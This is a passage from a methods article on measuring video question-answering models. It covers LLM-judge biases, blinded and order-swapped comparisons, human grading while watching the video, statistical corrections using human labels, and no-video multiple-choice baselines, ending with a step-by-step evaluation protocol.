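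The claims come from screenplays, and a finished film can differ from its screenplay. Two annotators checked 494 claims and agreed that 80.4% were factually supported. One annotator's doubt was enough to exclude a claim, so the other 19.6% were not necessarily false. But with this many in doubt, the reference material still needs checking even when an answer is divided into claims.

### Comparing two answers without names

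In another design, the judge chooses the better of two answers. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which multimodal judges chose between two outputs much as people did but were worse at giving scores. A direct choice also needs no cutoff on a five-point scale. But a judge may favour a model it recognises by name or the answer it reads first.

A blinded comparison hides which system produced each answer and randomizes the order of the answers. *Frames2LoRA*, which stores a video's content in a small set of added model weights, uses one to compare its answers with those of the same model given the video directly. The researchers labelled the answers Candidate A and Candidate B and randomized their order with a fixed seed so that others could reproduce it. They used the verdicts from this comparison as an additional check and kept separate scores as their main measure.

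Randomizing the order of the answers and swapping it have different effects. Suppose the tuned model's answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. Suppose also that in 40 of the 100 pairs, which are typical of the whole set, the judge picks the first answer regardless of content. In the rest, it picks the better answer.

| Order of answers | Wins for tuned model | Wins for SFT model | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
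| Tuned model always second | 36 | 64 | 0 |
| Random order | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Both orders, counting only consistent verdicts | 36 | 24 | 40 |

Randomising the order stops position from favouring either model, but position still adds noise and pulls the result towards an even split. Grading each pair in both orders reveals the 40 undecided pairs. The tuned model wins 60% of the rest, which matches the true share. In Islam and Song's test, swapping the answers changed some judges' preferences in about half of all pairs, so a comparison in only one order can be mostly noise.

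Hiding the models' names from a judge doesn't hide their writing styles. On ActivityNet-QA, the ordinary model behind the smaller version of *Frames2LoRA* often answered in one to three words, while *Frames2LoRA*, trained on captions, wrote much longer answers. *Frames2LoRA*'s word overlap with the references was 0.023, compared with 0.197 for the ordinary model, but the text-only judge scored the two about equally. A judge could easily tell them apart by length, and any preference for long answers would still affect the result.

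Blinding also doesn't show a text-only judge the video. Suppose the reference in the soup example is "bowl" and the judge has to choose between "a bowl" and "a glass jar". Even if it doesn't know which model wrote each answer and sees them in both orders, it will probably choose "a bowl" both times and be wrong.

### An arena with a judge that receives frames

*VideoAutoArena* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) let the judge see frames from the video. A language model invented users who might be interested in each video and wrote questions from their point of view. Two anonymous models answered each question using 64 frames and the subtitles. GPT-4o then chose the better answer or declared a tie, using 128 frames and the subtitles.

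The researchers converted the results of 12,479 such battles between 11 models into ratings like those used in chess. The expected chance that model i beats model j depends on the difference between their ratings, R:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

GPT-4o was rated 386 points above Aria, the best open model, so the formula predicts that it would win about 90% of their battles.

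The judge considered relevance, helpfulness and how well an answer followed instructions as well as accuracy, so the 90% figure doesn't mean GPT-4o was more accurate in 90% of cases. In one example, both models described the Guatemalan flag accurately, and Aria won because it gave more detail. The differences between proprietary and open models were larger for relevance and helpfulness than for accuracy. A tuned model could win such a comparison by being more helpful without being correct more often.

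GPT-4o was both the judge and the top-rated model. It may have deserved first place, but hiding the models' names can't stop a judge from preferring answers written in its own style. Luo and colleagues had people judge about 300 battles, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs 87.3% of the time. Having two to four models vote did not raise the agreement rate. The overall rate doesn't show whether the disagreements favoured GPT-4o.

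Human comparisons are scarce because they take a long time. Luo and colleagues' annotators completed about seven an hour. An earlier public site that asked visitors to compare video models had collected only 256 votes for 11 models in about six months.

### A human check that tests truth

People can find the errors that all these judges miss, but only if the check requires them to look at the video. In several of the validation studies described earlier, raters read only text, so their agreement with the judge couldn't reveal a faulty reference. A check that tests whether answers are true needs five safeguards.

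The raters must watch the video, or at least the part that contains the evidence. For long videos, the benchmark should record where that part starts and ends, and raters should see enough footage on either side to notice if those times are wrong. They should also be able to pause, replay and search the rest of the video, because people miss brief events too.

Human raters should not know which model wrote an answer. The order of the answers should vary between questions, and all answers should have the same formatting. Raters may still recognise a model's style, so it helps to ask them whether particular statements are true before asking for an overall grade.

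Raters should grade before they see the reference. In the physics study, false solutions led language models to deduct marks from correct answers, and a reference could influence people too. Raters can then read the reference and, if it conflicts with their grade, watch the video again. Keeping both grades also makes it possible to estimate how many references are faulty, by counting the conflicts that raters resolve against the reference.

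The sample should contain equal numbers of answers from both models, ideally to the same randomly chosen questions. If the raters checked only the SFT model's answers, they would miss new errors that appeared after tuning. If they checked only answers the judge accepted, they would miss its false rejections.

At least two people should grade each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The first two grades should stay on record, because how often those grades differ indicates how uncertain the human labels are.

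### Using human labels to correct the score

Human grades can also correct the judge's scores. Solving the earlier formula for the true accuracy, p, in terms of the measured score, m, and the judge's rates of accepting correct answers, t, and wrong ones, f, gives

$$p=\frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

In one of the worked examples, tuning raised f from 0.1 to 0.25, and the tuned model's measured score was 60.75%. With t at 0.9, its true accuracy is (0.6075 − 0.25) / (0.9 − 0.25), or 55%. The SFT model's measured score was 50%, and the same formula gives a true accuracy of (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), also 50%. The measured gain from tuning was therefore 10.75 points, while the true gain was 5 points.

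This correction works only if the researcher estimates t and f separately for each model. Applying the SFT model's error rates to both models would put the tuned model's estimated accuracy at 63.4% and increase the gain to 13.4 points. Pooling both models' answers to estimate the error rates would give a gain of about 14.7 points. With shared rates, the correction only divides the measured gain by t − f. It assumes the judge treated both models alike, so it enlarges a false gain as well as a true one.

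*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) also treats the judge's bias as a separate quantity for each model. It uses past human evaluations to estimate what the bias might be for a new model that people haven't evaluated, and tests this on 73 models from a public arena. The method assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a model trained on the judge's preferences.

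### How much 200 labels can tell

The estimates of t and f are themselves uncertain. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues derive an approximate variance for the corrected accuracy. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{N}+\frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_w}+\frac{p^2\,t(1-t)}{n_c}\right]$$

N is the number of answers the judge graded. Among the answers that people labelled, n_c were correct and n_w were wrong. Dividing by (t − f)² makes every source of uncertainty larger when the judge is weak.

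Suppose the judge grades 2,000 answers from each model and people label 200 of them. The table gives the 95% margins of error for the worked example, assuming the two models' samples are independent.

| Method | SFT model, true accuracy 50% | Tuned model, true accuracy 55% | Gain of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points | ±9.8 points |
| Judge's score, corrected with the labels | ±5.9 points | ±8.5 points | ±10.3 points |

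Neither method can establish a 5-point gain with 200 labels per model. The correction removes the bias but still leaves a range of about −5 to +15 points for the gain. For the tuned model, human labels alone are more precise, because the judge accepts too many of that model's wrong answers to add much information.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. A judge that recognises correct and wrong answers equally well must be right at least 85.4% of the time, even with unlimited answers to grade, and more often when a model's true accuracy is far from 50%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of text answers, and none met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which they regard as an easier task.

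They also tested the correction on win rates for six Chatbot Arena models. It brought the average bias close to zero, and its 95% intervals contained the rate based on human votes in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

### Comparing answers to the same questions

Grading both models' answers to the same questions makes better use of people's time, because easy and hard questions affect both models. Suppose only the tuned model is right on 12.5% of questions and only the SFT model on 7.5%, which is again a gain of 5 points. With 200 questions, the margin of error on that gain falls from 9.8 points to about 6.2. An 80% chance of detecting the gain would require about 620 questions. At seven comparisons an hour, one rater would need about 90 hours, though short clips should go faster.

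A judge can reduce this work if researchers use it to support the human labels. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula:

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U} g_j+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(z_j-\lambda g_j\right)$$

People and the judge both grade L questions, and the judge alone grades another U. For each of the L questions, let z be 1 if people find only the tuned model's answer correct, −1 if they find only the SFT model's answer correct, and 0 otherwise. Define g in the same way from the judge's verdicts on all the questions. The estimated gain is the average of g over the U questions plus the average of z − g over the L questions, which corrects for the average difference between people and the judge.

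The number λ sets how much the judge's scores affect the estimate. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only human labels. If λ is 1, the estimate is the gain measured by the judge minus the amount by which the judge's gain exceeds the human gain on the labelled questions. For example, if the judge's gain is 10.75 points and the excess is 5.75 points, the estimate is 5 points. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased. With a well-chosen λ, the estimate's variance is also no higher than it would be with human labels alone.

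How much human work this saves depends on the judge. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that when researchers can collect many automatic scores, the estimate becomes much more precise if those scores are close to the human ones. A text-only judge that grades by a faulty reference will save less work, but it won't bias the result as long as the human graders watched the videos.

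The labelled questions must be a random sample of the benchmark. Lee and colleagues show that this method becomes biased if the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the rest. The correction using t and f avoids this bias if the judge's error rates are the same in both groups.

### Multiple choice needs no judge but can reward guessing

Multiple-choice questions avoid judge errors altogether, but the options themselves can give the answer away.

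In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the questions and answer options from three common video benchmarks, without frames or subtitles. The table shows three of the models.

| Model, without video | Video-MME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
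| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

The researchers conclude that models can answer 40% to 60% of the questions from text alone, but some of these answers are lucky guesses. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 58% of the Video-MME questions correctly without the video. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer, it worked out about 44% of them, which is still a large share.

One question asks in which direction a person is pouring cooking oil. The options include the wok, the sink and the floor, so a model can choose the wok without seeing the video. Another asks what a climber relies on for support, and "a rope" is an easy guess. Newer models are better at this kind of reasoning, so a benchmark that once required the video may gradually stop requiring it.

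Guessable questions can also affect comparisons of a model before and after training. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all three benchmarks, then on only the questions that needed the video. With 16 frames, a version trained by reinforcement learning, Video-RTS, gained 1.3 points on all questions but 0.6 on those that needed the video. Another, TW-GRPO, gained 1.6 and 1.2 points. The researchers' own version, trained only on questions that GPT-5-mini had failed to answer from text, gained 2.2 and 2.3. These differences are small enough for chance to matter, but they show why a single accuracy figure can overstate an improvement in understanding video.

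A no-video baseline exposes this weakness. *SuperMemory-VQA* (Alam, Siam and colleagues, 2026) used one for questions about everyday life recorded with camera glasses. Without the video, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 23.8% of 1,017 multiple-choice questions about one participant's recordings, compared with 25% expected by chance. With a search system and frames from the recordings, the similarly sized Qwen-3-VL 8B scored 41.8% on the full benchmark.

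This is good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model can't guess the answers from the wording. It doesn't rule out that a stronger model could, and the test covered only one of ten participants. A baseline is most useful when researchers run it with the same models they are comparing.

Multiple-choice scores can also reflect a model's willingness to answer. Each question in *SuperMemory-VQA* has an "unanswerable" option. With the same search system, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 53.2% and the smaller Gemini-3-Flash scored 61.0%. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrongly chose "unanswerable" on 70.9% of the answerable questions, compared with 39.9% for Gemini-3-Flash. Tuning that made a model less cautious could therefore raise its accuracy without changing what it recognised.

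A script also can't detect the invented child in the soup example, because in multiple choice the model never writes a sentence. Multiple choice is a useful second measure of whether a model recognises what happened, but it can't replace checking open-ended answers.

The no-video baseline works for open-ended answers too. Suppose that after tuning, a text-only judge scores a model 8 points higher with the video and 7 points higher without it. Most of the gain probably doesn't come from better use of the video. The model may have become better at guessing or at writing answers that the judge accepts. People would still have to grade some answers to find out which.

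### A protocol for comparing a tuned model with its starting point

1. Before grading, decide how large a gain would matter and how many questions are needed to detect it. A wide margin can hide a real change. *Frames2LoRA* allowed a difference of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fall of 0.096 on one benchmark still counted as equivalent performance.
2. Give both models the same questions, frames, prompt and length limit. Run each model again without the video.
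3. Choose a judge that didn't select the training pairs. Record its exact version and prompt, and use question-specific rules if the benchmark has them.
4. Grade all the answers with that judge. Report refusals and answer lengths separately for each model.
5. Have a video judge compare the two answers to each question, with names hidden and in both orders. Count a verdict that changes with the order as undecided. On a sample of questions, repeat the comparison without frames and with the wrong video.
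6. Pick a random sample of questions and have people grade both models' answers while watching the video, without knowing which model wrote them and before seeing the reference.
7. Estimate t and f separately for each model. Report the gain from human labels alone and the gain from combining them with the judge's verdicts, each with its margin of error.
8. Add a multiple-choice test, and report the result for all questions and for those that neither model can answer without the video.
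9. If the human grades and the automatic scores favour different models, read the answers on which they disagree and watch those clips again before naming a winner.
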